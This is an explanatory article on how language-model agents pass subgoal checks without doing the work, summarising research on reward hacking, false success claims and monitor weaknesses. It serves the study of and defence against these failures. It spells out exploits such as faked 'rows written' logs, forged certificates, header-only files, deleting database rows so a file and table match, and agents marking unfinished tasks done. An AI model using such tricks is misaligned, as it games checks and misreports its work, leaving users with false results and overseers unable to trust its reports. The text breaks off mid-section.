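# How language-model agents pass subgoal checks without doing the work

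## What is a subgoal-completion check, and what counts as gaming one?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or the motors of a robot. The model's output becomes actions, and the results of those actions become its next input. A long task can take dozens or hundreds of actions, so many designs split it into subgoals, which are intermediate results that the plan requires. Each subgoal then needs a completion check, which is a decision about whether the agent has met it. Agents sometimes pass this check without having done the work.

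### The planner, the executor and the checker

Most of these designs share three roles. A planner breaks the task into an ordered list of subgoals, an executor acts in the environment to achieve the current subgoal, and a checker decides whether it succeeded. One model may fill all three. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, study agents that carry out tasks on live websites, and they write a plan as P = [g₁, …, gₙ]. For each subgoal g the executor produces a run of observations and actions that ends in some state s. The check is then a function:

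Φ(g, s) = 1 if the effects of g hold in s, and 0 otherwise.

A 1 sends the agent on to the next subgoal. A 0 leads to another attempt or to a new plan.

Φ is an ideal, because no checker can observe the whole state. In practice, the checker computes an estimate, Φ̂(g, s), from whatever it can observe. Gaming happens where this estimate differs from Φ. Aghzal and colleagues used a language model as a judge to produce the estimate. In *StructAgent* (2026), a design for agents that operate a desktop computer, the verifier for a single subgoal uses the task, the subgoal and its expected end state, the executor's response and actions, and screenshots from before and after.

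Some checkers can return more than two results. The verifier in *Goal2Skill* (2026), a robot manipulation system, returns "completed", "ongoing" or "failed". It returns "ongoing" when there isn't enough evidence to confirm completion, so the executor keeps working in doubtful cases that a yes-or-no checker might have passed.

A pass often does more than release the next subgoal. In *Learning and Verifying Progress*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a navigation system for a robot that follows route instructions, because they found that an executor's stop signal does not reliably mean that it has finished the subtask. When the executor signals a stop, a separate verifier checks camera frames from the current attempt and classifies the subtask as completed, unfinished or deviated. If the result is "completed", the system writes the landmarks into its memory, stores the robot's position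 as a trusted anchor, and hands out the next subtask. If the robot later strays, it returns to the latest anchor and tries again. A false pass is a check that reports success although the executor did not achieve the subgoal. Here, it would make the system store the wrong place as an anchor, and the robot would return to that place if it later strayed.

During training a pass can also trigger a reward, which needs a little more explanation and comes after the example.

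### One subgoal, four checks

Suppose a company asks an agent to send its finance team a summary of last month's billing. The planner's first subgoal is "report.csv holds one row for each of last month's invoices", and the company's database lists 412 of them. The later subgoals, which are to total the amounts by customer and mail the result, depend on this file.

The simplest check accepts the executor's report that the subgoal is done. If the agent says the export is complete, it passes whether the file holds 412 rows, holds 40 rows or does not exist. Such a report is a false success when it doesn't match the state of the environment. For this reason, people who build test environments tend not to rely on the agent's report. *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, gives no credit for a declaration of success unless the required physical conditions hold. *LegacyWorld*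 (2026), which tests agents on old desktop software, validates changes without using the agent's report, by comparing files, database rows and application state from before and after the run.

A language-model judge that reads the executor's log is harder to satisfy, because the log has to look like the log of an export. But the executor writes much of what the judge reads. A script can produce such a log by catching a database error without reporting it and then printing "412 rows written".

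A program can ignore the log and test a state predicate, which is a condition it evaluates on the environment itself. The simplest one here is that report.csv exists and is not empty. An agent can't pass this check just by saying it wrote the report, but a file with a header line and no invoices would pass, and so would an old file left in the folder.

The strictest of the four checks fetches last month's invoices from the database and compares them with the rows in the file. The header line and the old file both fail this check, but it can still be gamed in some implementations. If the program compares only the number of rows, 412 lines of filler pass. If the executor can write to the database, it can delete the invoices it failed to export so that the file and the table match. In a month with no invoices, a program that treats a missing file as an empty list will pass an agent that did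 nothing.

The benchmark τ-bench tests agents on customer requests, including some they should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that a trivial agent that returns empty responses, and so could not look up a ticket or interpret a fare rule, succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The result is for whole tasks, but by inference it also applies to any subgoal whose condition already holds before the executor starts.

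### When a pass is also a reward

Developers use the same kinds of check to train models. A policy is the rule a model uses to pick its next output, given what it has seen so far. In a language model, it is a set of probabilities that the model's weights determine. A reward is a number that scores an output or a whole run. In reinforcement learning, the policy makes many attempts, and the training program scores them and adjusts the weights to make behaviour with higher rewards more probable. This process repeats with the new weights.

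Nobody can compute how well an export really served the finance team, so training pays a substitute. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for the true reward and r̃ for the proxy reward, which developers build from human ratings, AI labels or programs. They define the proxy gap as

Δ = r* − r̃.

If training gives a reward of 1 for any report.csv that is not empty, a file with only a header gets a proxy reward of r̃ = 1 but a true reward of r* = 0, so Δ = −1. Wang and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that score highly on r̃ while degrading r*. They also cite a stricter formal definition, which requires that optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward.

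The weight update uses only the check's score. A full export and a file with only a header both score 1, so training reinforces both, and writing the header takes a single command.

### Gaming, mistakes and bad subgoals

An agent games a check when it passes by exploiting what the check fails to test, without achieving the subgoal. People easily confuse gaming with three other problems that can arise with subgoal checks.

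| Case | Does the subgoal hold? | Result of the check | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed check | No | Pass | The executor writes a header line and stops, because the check wants only a non-empty file |
| Honest mistake that the checker misses | No | Pass | The executor filters on the payment date instead of the invoice date, and the judge finds the log convincing |
| Correct step that the checker rejects | Yes | Fail | All 412 rows are right, but the program expects them in another order |
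| Bad subgoal, truly achieved | Yes | Pass | The file is perfect, but the finance team had asked for the whole quarter |

An agent can get a false pass by gaming the check or by making a mistake that the check misses. A rough way to tell these apart is to ask whether the behaviour would have any point if nobody ran the check. An agent that filters on the wrong date column is still trying to produce the export, so its behaviour would have a point without the check. Writing only a header and stopping has no purpose except to pass.

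Honest mistakes are common enough to obscure cases of gaming. Aghzal and colleagues describe an executor that had to filter for the "Safety department" but instead clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices. Another entered a ZIP code and carried on without looking at the search results. An executor that sincerely reports success after either mistake is not gaming the check, even though a weak checker would pass it.

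Wrong rejections come mostly from rules that are too narrow. *ChainWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, notes that rule-based checks can fail an agent that reaches the correct outcome in a way the rule's author did not foresee. Zhu and colleagues also note that badly built unit tests, the small programs that test one piece of code, reject correct code as well as accept wrong code. Tightening a check to prevent gaming can therefore make it reject some honest work.

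Bad subgoals are planning errors, and even a perfect checker would pass them once they were completed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) has a category for such errors, in which the agent understands the overall objective but splits it into steps that are incorrect, incomplete or in a poor order. Aghzal and colleagues compared model-written plans with human ones on 104 web tasks. When the model planned in ordinary language, 29.4% of its steps matched no human subgoal, compared with 15.4% when it planned in PDDL, a formal language that spells out each action's preconditions and effects. Many of those steps may have been redundant rather than harmful, so the figures are better read as an upper limit on harmful extra steps. They also do not count subgoals that the plan left out. *Goal2Skill* guards against bad plans by testing the overall goal once more after the last subtask, since finishing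 the planned steps does not prove that the task succeeded.

### Why intent is hard to establish

Gaming is hard to distinguish from error because investigators can't see what an agent was trying to do. The largest recent attempt to distinguish them from recorded behaviour is an audit at the data company Scale AI. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 runs that had passed one of five agent benchmarks to judge whether each deserved to pass. These were passes on whole tasks, so the audit gives no rate of undeserved passes for subgoal checks, but its labels are easier to apply to those checks than its numbers are.

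A program first scans each run for warning signs, such as commands that read a code repository's history. A language-model judge then labels the pass as legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation. A second judge tries to overturn that label, and another model settles any disagreement. Every pass counts as legitimate until a judge finds evidence against it. "Violation" is the audit's term for reward hacking. It requires evidence of a concrete bypass or misrepresentation, a knowing choice to use it (unless the act is inherently deceptive), and a real or intended effect on the grade.

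Many bad passes fail that test. In one run, the agent fetched a web article that listed works of art but received only the opening sentence, with no list entries. It then stated that a work was number 17 on the list and that it had verified everything. The auditors called the pass unearned but did not call it reward hacking, because nothing showed that the agent had aimed the claim at a weakness in the grading. In another run, the agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file when the grading rubric required an existing one. In a run that the auditors did label a violation, the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, a hash (a code that a program computes from some input). The agent used a made-up constant to produce a hash that began with those six characters. It did not state an intention to cheat in the log, but the auditors inferred one because the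 constant had no other justification.

Across all the groups of runs, the audit counted 196 tasks with a violation and 117 with an unearned pass that was not a violation. More than a third of the unearned passes were therefore not reward hacking by the audit's standard. The choice of label can greatly change a comparison between models. On 104 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, GPT-5.1 Codex had violations on 2 tasks and other unearned passes on 29, while GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 71 and other unearned passes on 2. The two models' rates are 2% and 68% if only violations count, but 30% and 70% if all unearned passes do.

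The violation rate fell in newer models. Among Anthropic's models on the same benchmark, it rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra had no violations on 96 passed tasks. Most of the drop came from agents no longer copying reference solutions out of the repository's history, and Luo and colleagues do not attribute it to better alignment. The auditors had not equalised access to that history, or to the network, between models.

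Human readers had trouble with the labels too. Two of the auditors independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate or unearned passes and agreed on 34 of them. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.25, because both auditors put nearly every run in the same class. The figures imply that they would have agreed on about 83% of runs by chance alone. The same auditor was harsher in all five disagreements, so the two seem to have read the runs similarly but used different thresholds for "unearned".

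It is safer to define gaming a subgoal check by behaviour, as above, and to treat intent as a separate claim that is harder to establish. A policy rewarded in training for producing header-only files will produce them whether or not it has anything like a plan to deceive.

### How false passes add up

A plan with ten subgoals gives ten opportunities for a false pass. If each step carries the same probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in n steps is

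1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.05 and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With three subgoals it is 14%, and with twenty it is 64%. Neither the executor nor the checker has to be terrible to produce a 5% chance per step. If the executor leaves a quarter of its subgoals undone and the checker accepts one in five of those (a false-positive rate of 20%), the chance is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05.

Steps in real runs are not independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and found that one wrong step makes the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. They judged steps by what the agent could have known at the time. They did not count false passes, so applying their finding to checks is an inference. If false passes cluster in the same way, the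 effect on the 40% figure depends on what the 5% measures. If 5% is the chance of a false pass when every earlier step went well, 40% of runs still contain at least one, and those runs go on to collect more. If 5% is instead the average over all steps, the same number of false passes falls in fewer runs, so fewer than 40% of runs contain one, but those runs contain more on average.

Later work may repair the damage from a false pass, but the odds are poor. Rahman and colleagues found that, after a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%. The final check also missed some errors, since some runs that counted as solved had fabricated a result instead of computing it.

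*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of long agent runs, reports that the first error tends to come early and that accuracy per step never recovers. It recommends checking intermediate steps wherever a test is easy to run, because waiting for the whole task to fail takes more time and resources. This advice is sound only if the intermediate tests are reliable. If the invoice check wrongly accepts a file with 40 rows, the agent totals 40 invoices and mails the sum to the finance team, and its record lists every subgoal as complete.

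## How does an executor learn to pass a check without doing the step?

Reinforcement learning can make false passes more common, but only if the executor already tries the shortcut sometimes and the checker sometimes accepts it. In the invoice task, suppose the executor occasionally writes a header-only file. A checker that counts the rows would give that file no reward, but if the checker accepts some of these files, each update makes them slightly more probable. The executor then writes them more often and is rewarded for them more often, so later updates raise their probability further.

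### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in one number. A policy's propensity for an exploit is the share of its attempts that use it. The checker's false-positive rate for that exploit is the share of those attempts it accepts. Exposure is the product:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate.

The average number of cheats that the checker rewards in a training step equals the number of attempts in that step multiplied by the probability that an attempt cheats and passes the check.

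Suppose a language-model judge checks the invoice export by reading the executor's log. If the executor prints "412 rows written" without exporting anything, the judge passes it half the time. If the executor also forges an audit certificate, the judge passes it 95% of the time. Suppose also that the executor prints the false line alone in 4% of its attempts and adds a forged certificate in 0.5%. The false line alone then gets past the judge in 2% of all attempts, and the forged certificate in about 0.5%. A developer who tested only the judge would worry most about the certificate, because that test doesn't measure how often the executor tries each method.

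| Exploit | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Rewarded cheats in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False "rows written" line | 4% | 50% | 2.0% | 5.1 |
| Forged certificate | 0.5% | 95% | 0.48% | 1.2 |

The false line earns a reward about four times as often, so it is likely to become common first, even though the judge catches it more often.

### Why hard steps are dangerous

Exposure is a count of rewards, but some rewards change the policy more than others. A common training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples a group of attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

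Take a group of eight attempts and a checker that pays 1 or 0, and let q be the share of the eight that it accepts. The mean reward is then q and the standard deviation is √(8q(1−q)/7), so an accepted attempt has the advantage

(1−q) / √(8q(1−q)/7) = √(7(1−q)/(8q)).

If the checker accepts one attempt in eight, q is 1/8 and the advantage is √(49/8), or about 2.5. If it accepts six, q is 3/4 and the advantage is √(7/24), or about 0.5. An accepted cheat therefore gets between four and five times as much weight on the hard prompt as on the easy one. If the checker accepts none of the eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. On a step the executor can't yet do honestly, a cheat that passes may be the only attempt that training reinforces.

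Failed cheating is also penalized less on hard prompts. A rejected attempt has the advantage −√(7q/(8(1−q))), which is about −0.35 on a hard prompt where q is 1/8 and about −1.6 on an easy one where q is 3/4. If we hold q fixed, an exploit that the checker accepts half the time has an average advantage of about +1.1 on the hard prompt and −0.5 on the easy one, so training reinforces it only on the hard prompt, even though the checker has the same flaw on both. In general, training reinforces an exploit on average only if its false-positive rate is higher than q.

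### Which exploit a policy adopts first

Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure, measured before training, predicts which exploit a policy will adopt first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A language-model judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The researchers chose one string to represent each of 14 families of these answers and measured how often each of seven judges accepted it across 471 problems.

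The policy produced strings from these families unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so the researchers added them to a short round of fine-tuning. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages between runs. This changed how likely the policy was to produce each family without changing any judge's false-positive rates. The researchers then ran GRPO for 300 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts per problem.

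Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure, which is the product of its false-positive rate and its propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

Six extra runs tested the factors against each other more directly. In one pairing, the policy claimed in about 2% of its responses that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. The policy gave an empty explanation of why the answer was correct in about 0.5% of responses, and the judge accepted that 90% of the time. The claim about algorithms won in both runs of this pairing, and exposure predicted the winner in all six runs.

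Exposure has a smaller lead over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a policy will exploit a given pattern at all. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 across the 24 core runs, and the false-positive rate alone scored 0.937. Testing the judge by itself therefore finds most of the patterns a policy will exploit, but it often fails to identify which one the policy will exploit first.

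A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a much worse guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. But it accepted a lone "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, while the older model did so on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

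None of the exploitation occurred on easy problems. The policy exploited the judge on the hard set in seven of the twelve pairs of core runs that differed only in problem set. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit was worth about 2.6 times as much on the hard set. The two sets also drew on different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

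Blocking the winning string in two runs did little good, because another exploit took hold only 10 and 20 training steps later than the original had. Exposure also predicts little about what happens after the first exploit has spread. In six runs a second exploit took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. The advantage formula explains this, because once the first exploit fills most of each group, q approaches that exploit's acceptance rate, and only something the judge accepts more often can still gain. The forged certificate in the invoice example could therefore eventually win if the executor kept producing it.

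These results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with a single final answer. The 12 runs with exploitation share only three fine-tuned starting points. In the main runs, the planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and three control runs without planted strings showed no exploitation. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which exploit becomes dominant once a policy produces several, but it doesn't show how often a policy would start producing them unaided.

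### Where the first cheats come from

Some policies pick up the habit in earlier training. Using *Countdown-Code*, a coding testbed built to study this, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that when hacking examples made up 1% of the fine-tuning data, the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning. The trained models also hacked on other programming tasks. Although difficulty can make a cheat more valuable in training, hacking rates were lower on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval benchmark. The suggested reason is that hacks are harder to carry out successfully on harder tasks.

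Sampling can also turn up new exploits. *SimHack* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, found that sampling more attempts per prompt can make hacking start earlier, because a rare exploit has more chances to appear and earn a reward. Hacking also started earlier when training moved from easy prompts to hard ones than under many other orders. One possible explanation, consistent with the advantage formula, is that this order concentrates the hard prompts late in training, when correct attempts are too rare to compete with exploits the policy has already found.

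### When the executor never tries the intended behaviour

Training can reinforce honest work only if it also appears in the samples. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move around small grids drawn in text. In the game Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track but earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. A separate hidden score measures whether it did what the designers intended.

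The agents learned to step back and forth on a single arrow tile. For the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the reward rose to about 22 while the hidden score ended near 0. Completing laps would have earned more, roughly 50, but the agents never sampled a full lap during training, and GRPO compares only sampled attempts. Before training, the same models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between reward and hidden score, so the gap came from reinforcement learning.

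Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, most of them in a game called Absent Supervisor, where agents can take a shortcut that breaks the intended rule without penalty while no supervisor is present. They replaced GRPO with GiGPO, a variant that credits individual steps by comparing actions taken from the same state. The agents still settled on the shortcut, because finer credit for steps could not help them find a route that none of them had taken. A prompt that urged exploration delayed the move to the shortcut but did not prevent it. Across the games, a small bonus for more varied outputs changed little, and a larger one made the outputs incoherent.

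The prompts described the grid and the available moves but left out the goal, so ambiguity may explain part of the failure. When a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, was told to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22 without further training. A reasoning version of the model scored 48 without that instruction. Executors in subgoal systems usually receive a written subgoal, which should make the intended behaviour easier to find than it was in these games.

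Boat Race is closer to subgoal checking than the mathematics experiments are, because the agent takes many actions and collects rewards along the way. But its arrow tiles don't check whether the agent completed a planned subgoal, so the comparison is an inference.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

Some cheating among the accepted attempts doesn't necessarily make training harmful, because correct work may be growing faster. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when it stops doing so. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) Let A be the share of attempts that the checker accepts, and h the share of those accepted attempts that are wrong. If the checker never rejects correct work, the share of correct attempts is

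C = A(1−h).

Write A′ and h′ for the rates at which A and h change during training. Correctness falls when

A·h′ > (1−h)·A′.

The left side is the correct work lost because cheats make up more of what the checker accepts, and the right side is the correct work gained because it accepts more attempts. The reward depends only on A, so it can keep rising whichever side is larger.

Moya and colleagues produced such a fall in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a table, but the checker tested only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last pair, so copying the hint was enough to pass. Earlier fine-tuning had included examples of copied hints, and before GRPO began, 39% of the model's answers were wrong but accepted. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while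 correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five repeat runs. A checker that reads only the last rows of report.csv would leave the same kind of gap, though the experiment scored single answers, not steps in a plan.

Training reinforces common cheats more than rare ones, because accepted answers affect the model's weights in proportion to how often they occur. In simulations with a simple policy, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. When it was 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. The outcome also depends on whether the changes that make correct answers more probable make cheats more probable too, as could happen if both use the same output format.

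Moya and colleagues prove that the training record of prompts, responses and checker verdicts looks exactly the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so a monitor can't be guaranteed to detect cheating without outside information about correctness. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, the same starting model reached 95.2% correctness. Their theory assumes a fixed checker that accepts all correct work, and exact, continuous updates rather than the sampled ones used in practice.

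### Exploits that work on many steps

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an exploit learned on one prompt can become more probable on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using 64 single-digit multiplication problems and a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. The checker accepted the correct product and exactly one wrong answer per problem. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer without changing the checker's overall false-positive rate.

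Before reinforcement learning, an average of 12.8% of each problem's accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this average to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the average ended at 16.0%, although individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. The difference was much larger under GRPO with groups of eight, where the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong fell by about 10 points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 points with a shared one.

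Each time the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes the model more likely to give that answer on every problem, and each rejection makes it less likely to. This effect across problems disappeared when Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the model. In the simplest case of their analysis, a wrong answer becomes more likely if the share of problems on which the checker accepts it exceeds the model's current pass rate. The full condition also weights each problem by how likely the model is to give that answer there and by how strongly the problems affect one another through the model's shared parameters.

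This matters when developers decide which checker errors to fix. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed the same number of accepted errors. One blocked a wrong answer shared by all the problems, and the other blocked wrong answers that differed between problems. Blocking the shared answer left true accuracy 8 points higher at the standard learning rate and 38 points higher at a larger one, a difference that developers would have missed by only counting the checker's errors.

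Li and colleagues suggest that sharing may explain why earlier studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning amplifies a checker's errors or only preserves cheats the model already had. They have not tested this on full-sized language models. They also planted the wrong answers themselves, and in some settings whether hacking rose or fell depended on the learning rate.

Generic exploits of subgoal checks probably deserve the most attention. An old report.csv can satisfy only the export check, but a log entry confidently claiming that the executor completed and verified the step might satisfy a weak judge at almost any subgoal, so training on many tasks would reinforce it repeatedly.

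### Applying this to a chain of subgoals

The selection argument carries over to subgoal checks with the fewest assumptions. When passing a subgoal check earns reward, exploits that the executor tries and the checker accepts will tend to become more common. None of these experiments measured exposure at the subgoals of a plan, but exposure has the same meaning there.

The advantage formula applies to subgoals only under some training schemes. Ordinary GRPO gives one advantage to a whole run, so a gamed export gets the same advantage as every other step. The calculation with q applies to a single subgoal if training compares several attempts at it from the same starting state. Agents may also exploit the way a program adds up rewards for different steps, a problem that doesn't arise with single answers.

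If the formula applies, splitting a hard task into easier subgoals should reduce the gain from gaming each one, because honest attempts pass more often and q rises. But every new subgoal also adds a check with its own loopholes. We can't tell from the experiments on single answers which effect is larger.

A gamed step can also make the next step hard. Suppose the executor passes the export check with a header-only file and then has to total the invoices by customer. No honest attempt can produce the right totals from that file, so unless the executor goes back and repeats the export, any attempt that passes will have cheated. If the checker accepts invented totals from just one attempt in a group of eight, that attempt gets the full advantage of 2.5.

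## What happens when the executor reports its own steps as done?

In the simplest subgoal systems, the executor reports that a step is done, and the system moves on without any other check. It accepts every false report, so the share of attempts that wrongly pass is the share in which the executor makes a false report.

### Designs that let the executor decide

Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, built a system for text-based simulations of household chores and science experiments. A planner writes one subtask at a time. With each action, the executor also outputs True or False for whether the subtask is complete. True ends the subtask and brings back the planner, which sees the task, the list of completed subtasks, a short summary of the last one and the current observation, but not the full history.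 If the executor wrongly outputs True, the unfinished subtask is added to the completed list, and the planner has mainly the summary and the current observation to catch the error with. The same language model acts as planner and executor and also writes the summaries.

Zhen and colleagues list the executor's reporting of its own steps as a limitation, because it can end a subtask too early or too late, which also damages the data that the system collects for training. Mistimed reports can't have done serious harm very often on household tasks, since the simulator judges the final result and the version built on Llama-3-8B completed 97.8% of 134 unfamiliar tasks. That version averaged 77.8 out of 100 on unfamiliar science tasks, so mistimed reports could have done more harm there.

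In one of the science runs, the executor had to heat water on a kitchen stove that turned out to be broken. The subtask ended with the water unheated, but the summary mentioned the broken stove, so the planner sent the executor to a foundry instead. The household version has less protection against unreported failures. Its policy learned from example summaries written by another model. For steps such as cleaning or heating an object, that model was instructed not to explain progress by unmet conditions or missing objects.

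In *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026), the executor also outputs an action and a flag, such as "Go to sidetable 1; False", and a True returns control to the planner. Writing True doesn't earn a training reward by itself, although it still ends the subgoal when the system is in use. In the household tasks, a program reads the recorded run and gives a reward of 1 when it detects that the executor has completed the subgoal. The science tasks use the simulator's own score.

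Coding agents use a similar arrangement over much longer tasks. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness, the software that runs an agent and supplies its instructions and files. This harness builds an application over many sessions, each of which starts with no memory of earlier ones. An initializer agent turns the request into a list of features, and a coding agent builds them one at a time. For a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 features, each with test steps and the status "passes: false", according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*. The coding agent changes the status itself. Zapvol's *Long-Running Harness* adds that the agent may edit only this field, which keeps it from rewriting a feature's description to match what it built.

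*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a 2025 engineering post from Anthropic, reports that agents marked features as complete without testing them end to end, as a user would. Anthropic responded by listing end-to-end test steps for each feature and having the agent carry them out in a browser. A summary of the post, published under the same title, notes that the agent still had trouble seeing some browser elements, such as pop-up alerts. The browser tests provide better evidence, but the same agent still runs them, interprets the results and edits the completion flag. A later Anthropic design added a separate evaluator. The 2025 post covers only flags on single subgoals and doesn't say how often they were false.

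### How often agents claim success after failing

The best figures on false reports come from reports made at the end of whole tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts false successes in two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, simulated customers ask an agent for help with flights, shop orders or phone service. A program scores each run 1 if the final state matches the task's specification, and 0 otherwise. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight recent models from the public leaderboard, and 1,730 of these runs had failed.

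Advani labeled the failures by searching each closing message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot", "unable to process" and "shall I proceed" counted as honest failure. A failed run was a false success if its message contained only completion phrases, an honest failure if it contained only failure phrases, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

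| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | 11% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The rates also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

A human reader labelled 200 of the failed runs without first seeing the phrase-based labels and agreed with 91.5% of them (κ = 0.86). The sample left out ambiguous runs, which were about a fifth of all failures. A bigger problem is that the label requires only a failed run and a confident closing message, so it covers both an agent that invented a refund and one that issued a refund for the wrong amount and sincerely reported it. The 45–48% is therefore a rate of false claims, only an unknown share of which is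 gaming.

Advani divides by failures because an agent can't falsely claim success on a task it completed. This share is also the false-positive rate of a checker that believes the closing message. In the airline and retail domains, such a checker would pass nearly half of all failed runs. But someone who relies on these claims also needs to know how many of them are false, which depends on how often the agent fails:

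false share of claims = f·p / (f·p + (1−f)·c)

Across tau2-bench, 17.5% of runs fail, and 35.6% of those failed runs end in a claim of success. If every successful run also ends in a claim of success, about 7% of all such claims are false.

The result is much worse in AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated apps such as email, payments and music. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database, so the runs can be labelled without searching for phrases. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs where they wrote a status, and Advani excluded them because a flag that never changes can't show what the agent concluded. The other two designs wrote a status in 1,879 failed runs, and it was "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). They wrote "success" 2,014 times in total, so about 71% of their success flags were false. This is about ten times the figure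 for tau2-bench, because the agents claimed success after a larger share of their failures and also failed about three-quarters of the runs in which they wrote a status. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the 71% is weak evidence about current agents.

Agents falsely claimed to have finished in 88% of their failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks and 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, they made an average of 23 calls before a false claim, compared with 37 in honest failures. If the same holds for subgoals, splitting a hard task into easy steps would reduce the number of failures, but the executor would report a larger share of the remaining failures as done.

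### Does a second party keep the agent honest?

Telecom had only 15 false successes. There, the customer can also change the state, for example by changing a setting on the phone, and can see whether a repair worked. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change anything. The low count might mean that a second party who can check the state prevents false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom is the only domain with such a party.

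Unclear labels don't explain the gap. Even if all the ambiguous telecom failures were false successes, false successes would make up only 21% of telecom failures, less than half the airline rate. The other 79% ended in messages that counted as honest. Telecom also differs from airline in that the work is mostly troubleshooting and the agents failed 11% of runs instead of 22%. An agent that can't repair a phone may be more likely to hand the customer to a human than an agent that can't process a refund.

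Even if the customer's access is the cause, agents might make fewer false claims, or they might make just as many and have the customer contradict them, so that the conversation continues and ends with a different message. Advani's labels can't distinguish these possibilities because they use only the closing message. If the customer's contradictions are the reason, a subgoal system would benefit only if someone examined the state after every step. A cleaner experiment would be to run the same telecom tasks with and without the customer's access to the phone.

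### Can a monitor find the false claims?

Advani also tested whether language-model judges could find the false successes, using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A score below 0.5 means the judge ranks more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

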